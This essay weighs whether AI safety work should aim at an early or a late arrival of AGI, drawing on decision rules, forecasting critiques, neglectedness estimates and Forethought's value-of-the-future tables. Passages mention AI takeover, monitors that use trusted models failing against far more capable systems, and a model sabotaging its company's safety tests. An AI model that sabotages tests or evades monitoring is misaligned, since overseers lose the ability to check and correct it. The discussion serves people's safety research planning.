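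In *robust decision-making*, planners look for a plan that works acceptably across many possible futures. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for long-range problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Planners test a proposal against many different scenarios, find the ones in which it fails, and revise it.

With the payoffs in the table, a funder might insist on doing at least half a unit of good whether AGI arrives early or late. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, she has to put at least a sixth of her budget into early-aimed work and at least half into late-aimed work. If she gives early AGI a 20% probability, spending a sixth on early-aimed work and the rest on late-aimed work has an expected value of 0.77 units, about 4% less than the 0.80 from spending everything on late-aimed work. In exchange for that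 small loss, she does some good even if AGI comes early. But the half-unit standard is her own choice, and no division of the budget would achieve more than three quarters of a unit in both scenarios.

A researcher who can't divide her time would have to look for a project useful in both scenarios. If such a project did 0.9 units of good whenever AGI came, it would have a higher expected value than either specialised project at a 20% credence in early AGI. Minimax regret would still favour early-aimed work, because that project would do 2.1 units less good than the best option if AGI arrived early. Robust decision-making is the more sensible rule for people who don't trust forecasts, though they still have to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable.

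### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no one has a sound basis for the probability of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can support a probability only with records of similar past events, a reliable model, or her own judgement. Car insurers have records of similar drivers. Researchers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts and calculating how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. But nothing like losing control of a superintelligence has happened before, and nobody can model technological progress and politics as reliably as asteroids.

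Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

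Past results can't show which forecasters to believe about very small probabilities, because errors there hardly affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Let ε be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, the average difference between their scores is roughly ε². The random noise in an average of *N* scores shrinks as 1/√*N*, so the difference becomes visible only when *N* is around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts when ε is 1%.

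This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast of 20%. If events that someone gives a 20% chance happen only 10% of the time, about a hundred forecasts are usually enough to reveal the error. AGI will arrive only once, so those forecasts would have to be about other things. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted earlier AI milestones well is likely to do well on later ones.

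They complained that AGI forecasts use badly defined milestones. When they were writing, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought such results were too poor a guide to AI's effects to predict even whether it would replace workers.

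They also suspect that forecasts of extinction run too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The same selection could exaggerate the chance of an early arrival, though superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

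Rough guesses can gain authority as people repeat them. In autumn 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have wanted a figure about a thousand times lower.

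Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They object mainly to governments using these probabilities to restrict what people may do, for example by banning open releases of AI models, because they think a government owes the people it restricts a justification that doesn't rest on disputed guesses. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A researcher choosing a project or a foundation spending its own money doesn't need a justification of that kind.

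Private planners still have reason to share some of these doubts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people are often unsure whether a policy would do good or harm, let alone how much. Leverage is just as hard to estimate. Forecasters of AI milestones learn how well they did, but nobody has a track record of estimating how much more a research project will achieve if AGI comes in 2028 rather than 2040. For many planners, leverage, rather than the probability of early AGI, is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

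### Building resilience whatever the date

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies without weighing probabilities. The policies should help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions prove wrong. They put most emphasis on *resilience*, by which they mean making harm from a shock less likely and less severe. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. They call these "no regret" policies because they expect them to be useful however AI develops.

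Most people preparing for an early arrival would welcome these policies, but "no regret" makes them sound cheaper than they are. Money that a government spends on teaching the public about AI can't also go to securing AI companies against theft. Some of the policies, such as a reporting rule, could be passed in months, while others, such as building technical expertise, might take years. If a government can't do everything at once, what it does first should depend partly on how soon it thinks AGI could come.

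Resilience also offers limited protection against an AI takeover, because people can recover from a disaster only if they still have the power to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. They still argue that precaution is a poor fit for AI, because its risks are hard to identify before people start using it. Their argument is persuasive for most accidents and misuse, but less so for a single failure that nobody could undo.

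Their advice also fits best with the view that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", as Narayanan puts it in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*. In a more recent talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, given at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

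Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, to limit how fast society is transformed. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to "become central". They also call for evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. The discontinuity Narayanan allows for is much the same scenario that people with short timelines are preparing for, so the two sides disagree largely about how likely it is.

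Someone who refuses to estimate that likelihood still has to act. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend, for now, some policies that they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition through open releases of models. Suppose an open release would do 1 unit of good if AI develops as they expect, and 9 units of harm if it helps a superintelligence escape control. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is below 10%. A government that allows it is acting as if the chance is that low, even if nobody has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently, which would limit the damage from many mistakes, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

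Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends probabilities more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that they are useful even for unique events in the distant future and can inform policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay objected that if we know too little to justify restricting AI development, we also know too little to share their confidence that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to do good if the risk is high as well.

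Planners often don't need an exact probability, because they only need to know whether it is above or below their threshold. Suppose someone trusts the forecasts only enough to say that an early arrival has between a 10% and a 40% chance. If she thinks early-aimed work has ten times the leverage, the threshold is 9%, which is below her whole range, so she should choose that work even though the forecasts are vague. If she thinks it has three times the leverage, the threshold is 25%, in the middle of her range, and the forecasts aren't precise enough to decide between the options. She then has good reason to look for a project that is useful in both scenarios, or to find out more about the leverage.

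## Why work may achieve more if AGI arrives early

In March 2026 Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's essay for Forethought. He agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thought most people, or at least most of the field's skilled labour, should still focus on an early arrival.

His main reason was leverage. He thinks an early arrival is more *neglected*, meaning that others put less effort into it. He also thinks it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, that an early arrival is more dangerous, and that people reason better about events in the near future. He added that an early arrival is fairly likely, and that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

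Greenblatt needs the leverage arguments less than most people do. He gives even odds to fully automated AI research within five years, so work aimed at an early arrival only has to match the leverage of work aimed at a late one. At Ord's 20%, it needs more than four times as much leverage.

### Neglectedness

If AGI arrives in five years, the people who have worked on its risks will mostly be those working on them now, plus a few years of new recruits. If it arrives in fifteen years, many more people will have joined, and everyone will have had more time to work.

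Suppose the field does one unit of work this year and grows by 40% a year, roughly its recent pace. By one count, full-time staff at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The field would then do 11 units of work in five years and 386 in fifteen. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, an extra unit of work is worth 35 times as much in the five-year case. The ratio falls to about 10 if the field grows by 20% a year, 5 if it grows by 10%, and 3 if it doesn't grow.

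Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it might take anywhere from a hundred units of work to a hundred thousand, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan set out much of this argument in 2023, when he was trying to decide how valuable outreach to students was. He imagined that only 500 people would ever work on the problem, and that they thought AGI equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If it didn't arrive in 2033, all of them would spend the next decade preparing for 2043. So to give both dates equal effort in total, they would have to spend the whole first decade preparing for 2033. If they split their time evenly during the first decade, the earlier date would get a third as much work as the later one.

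Jeyapragasan concluded that the arguments for focusing on short timelines were moderately stronger than those for long ones, mainly because short timelines were more neglected, though some people who read his drafts disagreed. He was less sure that this held for young and inexperienced people, who would be able to do much more if AGI came late. He expected the field to grow, and so far it has.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the growth will continue. At 40% a year, the workforce would multiply more than a hundredfold by the fifteenth year. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that if years pass without a transformation, people may instead decide that those who warned about AI were wrong, and the field could lose much of its influence. A late arrival might then be more neglected than the calculation suggests. Some later work may also exist only because of work people do now, as Cotton-Barratt's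 second model assumed. In that case, a large future workforce is partly a reason to build the field today.

With a 20% credence, neglectedness alone would still favour early-aimed work at 10% growth, though only just. It wouldn't if the field stopped growing.

### Whether the problem is still neglected

AI risk received far more public attention in 2026 than when Greenblatt and Jeyapragasan wrote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

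Other polls suggest that the concern is shallower and older than those figures imply. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives already had that worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

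Far fewer people also work on AI safety than worry about it. The 1,100 people counted in 2025 included policy and advocacy staff as well as technical researchers. The count missed some academics and others who work on safety without calling it that, and it came before the surge in attention. But even if the true figure is now ten times as high, it is small compared with the number of people working on other global problems. Britain's statistics office estimated that the country had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023.

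The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", then met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Lawmakers were still considering what to do, if anything. A promise by companies to police themselves adds little safety research, though it might change how they use what researchers find.

So the problem now gets attention, but too few people can do the work. The surge in attention may even strengthen the case for work aimed at an early arrival. Public worry can lead governments to fund laboratories and lead universities to train researchers, but most of that effort would come too late for an AGI built in 2028. It would add much more to the work done before a late arrival, so extra work aimed at a late arrival would lose more of its value than extra work aimed at an early one.

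Political campaigning is the main exception, because a government with public support can pass a law or agree to a pause quite quickly. The debate is much more crowded than it was in 2023, but politicians may be more willing to listen, so it isn't obvious whether one more campaigner achieves less than before.

### Knowing who will build it, and how

People preparing for an early arrival can make good guesses about who will build AGI and what it will look like. Taylor and MacAskill write in their Forethought note that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have automated it. They see a substantial chance that China will be ahead in 2035, and they consider China and the United States about equally likely to lead in 2045. The leading companies could also change by 2035, and a government might be running the main project.

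The methods are also easier to foresee if AGI arrives early. Nine years before Ord wrote his essay, large language models didn't exist. A researcher preparing for 2028 can test a safety method on systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones, while a researcher preparing for 2045 may have to guess what kind of system will need it. Trevor Levin argued in the newsletter Multiplier in June 2026 that research aimed at a late arrival is at a disadvantage both because more people will work on the problem later and because researchers have to speculate about circumstances that may be quite different from today's.

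The field's history gives some support. Jeyapragasan reported in 2023 that many people in AI safety considered most early alignment work very unlikely to be useful, largely because the people doing it had known so little about what advanced AI would be like. But the researchers Cotton-Barratt surveyed in 2015 thought predictability made early-aimed work only 1.5 times as relevant. If they were about right, predictability matters much less than neglectedness, and wouldn't come close to justifying early-aimed work by itself if the chance of AGI arriving early is 20%.

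Even an early AGI could be unfamiliar. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will probably be because AI has greatly accelerated AI research. The field might then go through a decade's worth of new methods in a year or two, and a safety technique designed for the models of 2026 could be out of date by the time anyone needed it. The argument is more reliable for people and institutions, which don't change faster just because research does. For example, an arrival before January 2029 would almost certainly fall within the current presidential term, however much the technology had changed.

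### Thinking more clearly about near events

Greenblatt also expects people to reason better when they plan for an early arrival, because they can work in what he calls "near mode". The term comes from a psychological theory that people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. He thinks near mode helps in several ways, mostly by avoiding cognitive biases.

Plans for an early arrival may be quicker to test. A researcher studying how a particular company could tell next year that a model was sabotaging its safety tests can try to defeat the company's current procedures and find out within months if her idea doesn't work. Someone designing institutions for 2040 may not get such a clear answer for years, so he can more easily go on believing in a bad plan.

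Greenblatt offers no evidence for the size of this effect, and deadlines bring their own biases. People regularly underestimate how long their projects will take, which is a much bigger problem if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty. They may also confuse what is vivid with what is important. Ord suggests that anyone who takes a late arrival seriously should spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.

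The benefits of concreteness and predictability overlap, since people can picture an early arrival in detail partly because they know who is likely to be involved. A planner who counts both in full would count part of the advantage twice. Levin treats them together, as reasons why work aimed at an early arrival is more tractable. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that such work is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everyone should do it.

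### More danger to remove

Greenblatt believes work usually achieves more in a riskier world, because there is more risk to reduce. He says this depends on his views about how large the risk is and which kinds of work are most effective.

An early arrival would probably be riskier. Fewer people would have prepared for it, and AI would probably improve faster afterwards. Taylor and MacAskill explain in their Forethought note that AI can speed up the writing of better software before it can speed up the building of chip factories, so an early takeoff is more likely to rely on software alone, which can improve very quickly. If AI is easy to improve, AGI would also both arrive sooner and progress faster afterwards. A fast takeoff weakens some of the best defences, which use older, trusted AI systems to monitor newer ones, because a monitor may miss what a far more capable system is doing.

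Taylor and MacAskill think it quite likely that the risk is lower if AGI comes later, but they take seriously one reason it might not be. Today's systems learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values before their makers train them to act on it. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to make safe. An early AGI would probably come from today's methods, so it might be safer than a later one built in some other way.

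In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney bases an argument he calls "firefighting" on this difference in risk. Suppose an early arrival has a 20% chance and would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe, while a late arrival has an 80% chance and would bring a 5% risk. The early arrival contributes 6 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 0.30) and the late one contributes 4 (0.8 × 0.05). The total risk is 10%, and 60% of it comes from an early arrival, although that has only a 20% chance. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe might conclude that 60% of the effort should go toward preparing for an early arrival.

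Preparing for a late arrival can prevent more risk even if an early one is more dangerous, because people may be able to remove a larger share of the late risk. Suppose the early scenario carries 6 percentage points of risk and the late one 4. If a research programme could remove a tenth of the early risk or half of the late risk, it would prevent 0.6 points in the first case and 2 in the second, so it should prepare for a late arrival.

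Jeyapragasan made a similar point in 2023. He argued that how bad things would be if AI arrived by a given date should affect people's plans only as a clue to how much the outcome could change. He said probabilities near 50% are probably easier to shift than those near 0 or 100%.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each unit of effort improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by the same small proportion. If the risk is *r*, a unit of effort reduces it by an amount proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), which is largest when *r* is 50% and close to zero when catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible. The last column of the table shows the early scenario's share of the total risk removed if each scenario receives one more unit of effort. The chance of an early arrival is 20% throughout.

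| Risk if early | Risk if late | Early share of all risk | Early share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 53% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 32% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 9% |

In the original example the correction is small, reducing the early scenario's share from 60% of all the risk to 53% of the risk removed. But if the early risk is 90% instead of 30%, the early scenario accounts for 82% of all the risk and only 32% of the risk removed. A higher risk is therefore a reason to focus on an early arrival only up to a point, and anyone who thinks an early arrival is nearly hopeless has a reason to focus on a later one.

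The argument also holds only if the risk from a late arrival is low. If that risk is 20% instead of 5%, most of the total risk comes from late arrival, and the early scenario's share of the total is not much higher than its probability. Delaney therefore offers the argument only to people who think the overall chance of catastrophe is quite low.

In the model, a unit of effort improves the odds equally in both scenarios. If the early scenario is also more neglected, an extra unit would improve the odds more there, and that scenario would account for a larger share of the risk removed than the table shows.

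### Access to the leading companies

Safety researchers currently know many of the people who would build an early AGI. Taylor and MacAskill observe in the Forethought note that many safety researchers work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. This makes the companies more likely to adopt new safety methods and to take unusual concerns, such as the welfare of AI systems, seriously. Taylor and MacAskill expect this influence to fade as the field becomes more crowded. Researchers would also probably find it harder to reach decision makers in a government project than company executives now, and they would have even less influence if China took the lead.

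Knowing the people in charge doesn't guarantee influence over what they do, especially when safety is expensive or takes time. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, the company let outsiders investigate its research but then redacted most of what they found most informative.

Some people doubt that this access does any good. One reader of Greenblatt's reply objected that Anthropic and other companies use similar reasoning to justify building more advanced AI: they say it could be coming soon, so they should get to the forefront and try to make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. Another reader argued that companies founded to create AGI can't choose to slow down, so it makes no difference whether their employees care about the outcome. The second claim seems too strong, given that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown with support from rival companies, although calling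 for one is much easier than carrying it out. The first is harder to dismiss, because researchers who keep their access by helping a company compete may bring AGI closer, and that harm must be subtracted from the value of their influence.

Ord told Wiblin that he also worries about people in AI safety sacrificing their principles to please whichever companies are in the lead. If AGI comes in the late 2030s, those companies may no longer matter, and the researchers will have given up some of their credibility for nothing.

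Access to leading AI companies probably helps most when people already have it. A researcher inside one might get it to use a new test within weeks, while someone with no contacts there would have to spend part of the time before an early arrival making some.

### The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously

Greenblatt says he has the most sympathy for an objection based on "better futures" work, which aims to improve the future if humans avoid AI takeover, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. If a large share of all effort should go to this work, and if it achieves more when AGI comes late, then many people should focus on preparing for a late arrival. Greenblatt doesn't currently accept either premise, but he is very uncertain about both.

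Taylor and MacAskill lean towards the second premise. In their Forethought note, they tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover plan for AGI to arrive around 2045. On preventing takeover, though, they largely agree with Greenblatt about experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. They think it plausible that such people can reduce the risk more if AGI arrives early, because there would be little time to train anyone else, and that the difference is large enough to justify focusing on that case.

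Delaney also finds the case for acting on shorter timelines only "a bit stronger" overall. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived. On Ord's forecast, that falls between 2031 and 2038. On Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, it falls between late 2028 and early 2031. So two people who accept the same arguments about leverage could still aim at dates several years apart. Delaney would have people at the leading companies aim earlier than the 30th percentile and school pupils aim later, even if they all had the same forecast.

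## Why work may achieve more if AGI arrives late

People who think AI takeover is very likely have a special reason to prepare for a late arrival of AGI. An early arrival may be so dangerous that extra work would hardly change the outcome, while extra work might still prevent a takeover if AGI arrives late.

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* makes the general point that the same improvement in odds can raise one project's chance of success much more than another's. One of his characters wants to rescue a badly run company that builds drones for buying and selling goods. The odds against the company producing secure software are a million to one. Good advice might cut them to 200,000 to one, a fivefold improvement that still leaves the company almost certain to fail. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%,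 but it would add only four percentage points if the chance were already 95%.

### The S-shaped success curve

A graph of the chance of success against preparedness is therefore shaped like an S. It is nearly flat where failure is almost certain, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again where success is almost certain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

*Q = 1 / (1 + e^(d − x))*

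Here *Q* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *x* is how well people have prepared, and *d* is how hard the problem is. The slope of the curve is *Q*(1 − *Q*), so extra preparation again does the most good when the risk is near 50%.

A planner can compare early-aimed and late-aimed work by multiplying each slope by her credence in the corresponding arrival date. The table shows the results for two people who both give an early arrival a 20% chance but disagree about the danger. Its last column shows how likely an early arrival would have to be for each to prefer early-aimed work.

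| | Risk if early | Risk if late | Weighted gain if early | Weighted gain if late | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042 | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.038 | 18% |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.192 | 83% |

The optimist should lean towards preparing for an early arrival, but his two figures are so close that almost any other consideration could reverse the choice. The pessimist gets about twenty times as much from preparing for a late arrival as from preparing for an early one. She has less reason than the optimist to work on an early arrival because she thinks it is far more dangerous than he does.

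She should still change her mind if an early arrival is more than twenty times as neglected as a late one. By the earlier calculation, it would be 35 times as neglected if the safety field kept growing by 40% a year, but only 10 times at 20%. So even someone this pessimistic needs a view on how fast the field will grow before choosing which arrival date to prepare for.

The calculation also assumes that work can reduce a 60% risk. Someone might give the same figure because she is 60% sure that alignment is impossible and 40% sure that AI companies will achieve it without help. Her work would make no difference in either case, and the gain from preparing for a late arrival would be close to zero instead of 0.192.

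### Playing to your outs

Delaney calls the pessimist's reasoning "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is far behind works out which cards could still win and plans as if one will turn up. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, applied it to AI in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He was replying to a half-joking post in which Yudkowsky said humanity was almost certainly doomed and should try to "die with dignity".

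Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, a fivefold improvement in the odds counts the same whatever the starting odds, even if it barely changes the probability. Ladish did not object to the strategy, but he found the slogan depressing and thought people would work harder if they looked for ways to win.

Odds are worth caring about when success looks remote because improvements add up. The pessimist gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving an early arrival. A fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that to 21%, and a second would raise it to 57%. The same two improvements would raise the chance of surviving a late arrival from 40% to 94%. Weighted by her credences, the late gain is about four times the early one, whereas for a small contribution it is twenty times. A large foundation, or a field that can act together, should therefore consider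 everything it could achieve in each scenario, not only the next step.

Readers of Ladish's essay pointed out that card players can usually calculate their outs, but nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. There is also a danger that people will plan for a world where their favourite scheme happens to work. One reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make roughly one such assumption before making more becomes a bad idea. Ladish agreed that people shouldn't count on a particular unlikely scheme, and said that for now the work might mostly be searching for outs.

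Counting on a late arrival is more reasonable than counting on most other routes to a good outcome, because someone who gives it an 80% chance isn't assuming anything improbable, and it doesn't depend on a clever plan. The case for aiming work at a late arrival weakens as timelines get shorter. If the pessimist gave an early arrival a 90% chance, work aimed at it would do nearly twice as much good as work aimed at a late one, even though the work aimed at an early arrival would probably fail.

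She could also try to make an early arrival less likely. Each percentage point of probability that she moved from early to late would cut her estimate of the total risk by 0.35 points, because she puts the risk at 95% if AGI arrives early and 60% if it arrives late. The optimist's estimate would fall by 0.25 points. Both therefore have reason to delay AGI if they can find a safe way to do it. One of Ladish's readers worried that people who saw buying time as the only hope would convince themselves to try reckless plans, because it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem.

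### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

So far the comparison has treated every future without a catastrophe as equally good. In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill dropped that assumption. They accept that an early arrival is more neglected and probably riskier, but think people who consider only those two factors overlook how good the future would be if humans avoided a takeover.

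They distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the risk of AI takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, as "better futures" work such as preventing coups aims to do. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, they add the two together:

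*total gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)*

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if takeover is avoided, on a scale from 0 (no better than takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript 0 means without the work, and 1 means with it. Suppose the work raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 72% and the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.21. Its takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and its trajectory impact is 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072.

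Work on either problem is therefore worth more if the other is under control. Researchers who prevent an AI takeover achieve less if a dictator then controls everything, and campaigners who prevent a coup achieve nothing if AI takes over anyway.

Under the formula, the two kinds of work can also call for planning around different arrival dates. Takeover work achieves most when the outcome is in doubt, while trajectory work becomes steadily more valuable as survival becomes more likely. The optimist above gives humanity a 70% chance of surviving an early arrival and a 95% chance of surviving a late one. If he could improve the future by the same amount in either case, trajectory work aimed at a late arrival would be worth 5.4 times as much to him as trajectory work aimed at an early one (0.8 × 0.95 against 0.2 × 0.7). To the pessimist it would be worth 32 times as much. The optimist could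 therefore consistently aim at an early arrival if he worked on preventing takeover and at a late one if he worked on preventing coups.

### What more time would change

Taylor and MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, AI improves so quickly that people have little time to use AI systems for safety work before superintelligence arrives. In the 2035 scenario, people have had ten years to get used to AI at least as good as that of early 2026, though progress may have stalled for a while. In the 2045 scenario, AI has been deeply integrated into the economy for years, and people may be able to use much more human-level AI labour during the final acceleration.

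If AGI arrives late, people who worry about AI would have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and Taylor and MacAskill think similar growth could continue for another 10 to 20 years. At 10%, resources would grow 2.6-fold in ten years and 6.7-fold in twenty. At 25%, they would grow about 9-fold and 87-fold.

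The evidence for that range is thin. Taylor and MacAskill cite an estimate by Benjamin Todd that the number of effective altruists grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Donors' commitments rose from $10 billion to $46 billion between 2015 and 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Taylor and MacAskill put the growth without FTX at 24% a year, though over the six years it is about 20%. They acknowledge that the movement could fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its values, and suggest allowing for this in the growth rate. For example, if resources grow by 15% a year but have a 5% chance each year of disappearing, they grow by only about 9% a year in expectation.

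Growth also helps less than these multiples suggest. If returns are logarithmic, the good a person does depends on her share of everyone's effort. Someone whose resources grow exactly as fast as the field's has the same share in 2035 as in 2027, so she does no more good by waiting. She would do more only if her resources grew faster than the field's.

Better understanding is harder to discount in this way, because one person's discovery can make everyone's work more useful. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 would allow eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as science, philosophy and the design of institutions, perhaps with help from AI. Taylor and MacAskill note that researchers have only recently published detailed studies of some important dangers, including coups that use AI and a gradual loss of human influence. After another decade, researchers might know much better how to respond.

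A slower takeoff would give governments more warning and more time to use AI to work out a response. Taylor and MacAskill expect this to help most with problems that almost everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. They rank catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public debate, and the corruption of people's values.

Delaney adds that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI regulation may achieve more if AGI arrives under a later president. This reason applies to any arrival after January 2029, so it favours the early 2030s as much as the 2040s.

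Taylor and MacAskill think the main drawback of a late arrival is that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. The United States controls the supply of advanced chips, but China may learn to make its own. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on making large numbers of chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. A longer wait would also leave more time for someone to engineer a pandemic with AI's help, or for the great powers to go to war over AI, before superintelligence made either less likely.

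### The estimate, factor by factor

To weigh these effects, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without AI takeover for all three dates. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and listed four obstacles to reaching such a future. Each probability in the table assumes that AI has not taken over and that humanity has got past the obstacles above it. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the value of the future.

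| Probability of | Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | Taylor | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| | MacAskill | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | Taylor | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| | MacAskill | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | Taylor | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | MacAskill | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | Taylor | 50% | 55% | 40% |
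| | MacAskill | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as printed** | Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The risk depends on whether a country gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining such a lead at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and the risk of extreme concentration if it does at about 50%. She puts the United States' chance at 85%, 55% and 35% for the same dates, and the risk of a coup if it gains the lead at 22%, 10% and 7%. For 2027, the total risk of extreme concentration is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% chance of avoiding it shown in the table.

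MacAskill reasons similarly. He puts the chance that any country becomes dominant at 90% if AGI arrives in 2027, 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. Over the same dates, his estimate of the chance that the United States beats China to AGI falls from 95% to 80% and then 50%. Both authors consider 2035 better than 2027 because the risk of an American coup is lower, and 2045 worse than 2035 because Chinese dominance is more likely.

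The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Both authors think a longer wait slightly raises the risk, but it hardly affects their totals.

"Good enough" values are those that would lead people to a near-best future if they thought about them carefully. Taylor worries that an early arrival would tempt leaders to lock in a hasty choice. MacAskill is much more pessimistic for every arrival date. He notes that even if more than 20 people hold power, the group might be only slightly larger than that, and a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with suitable values. He also gives some weight to the view that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism would have good enough values. This is the main reason his totals are so much lower than Taylor's.

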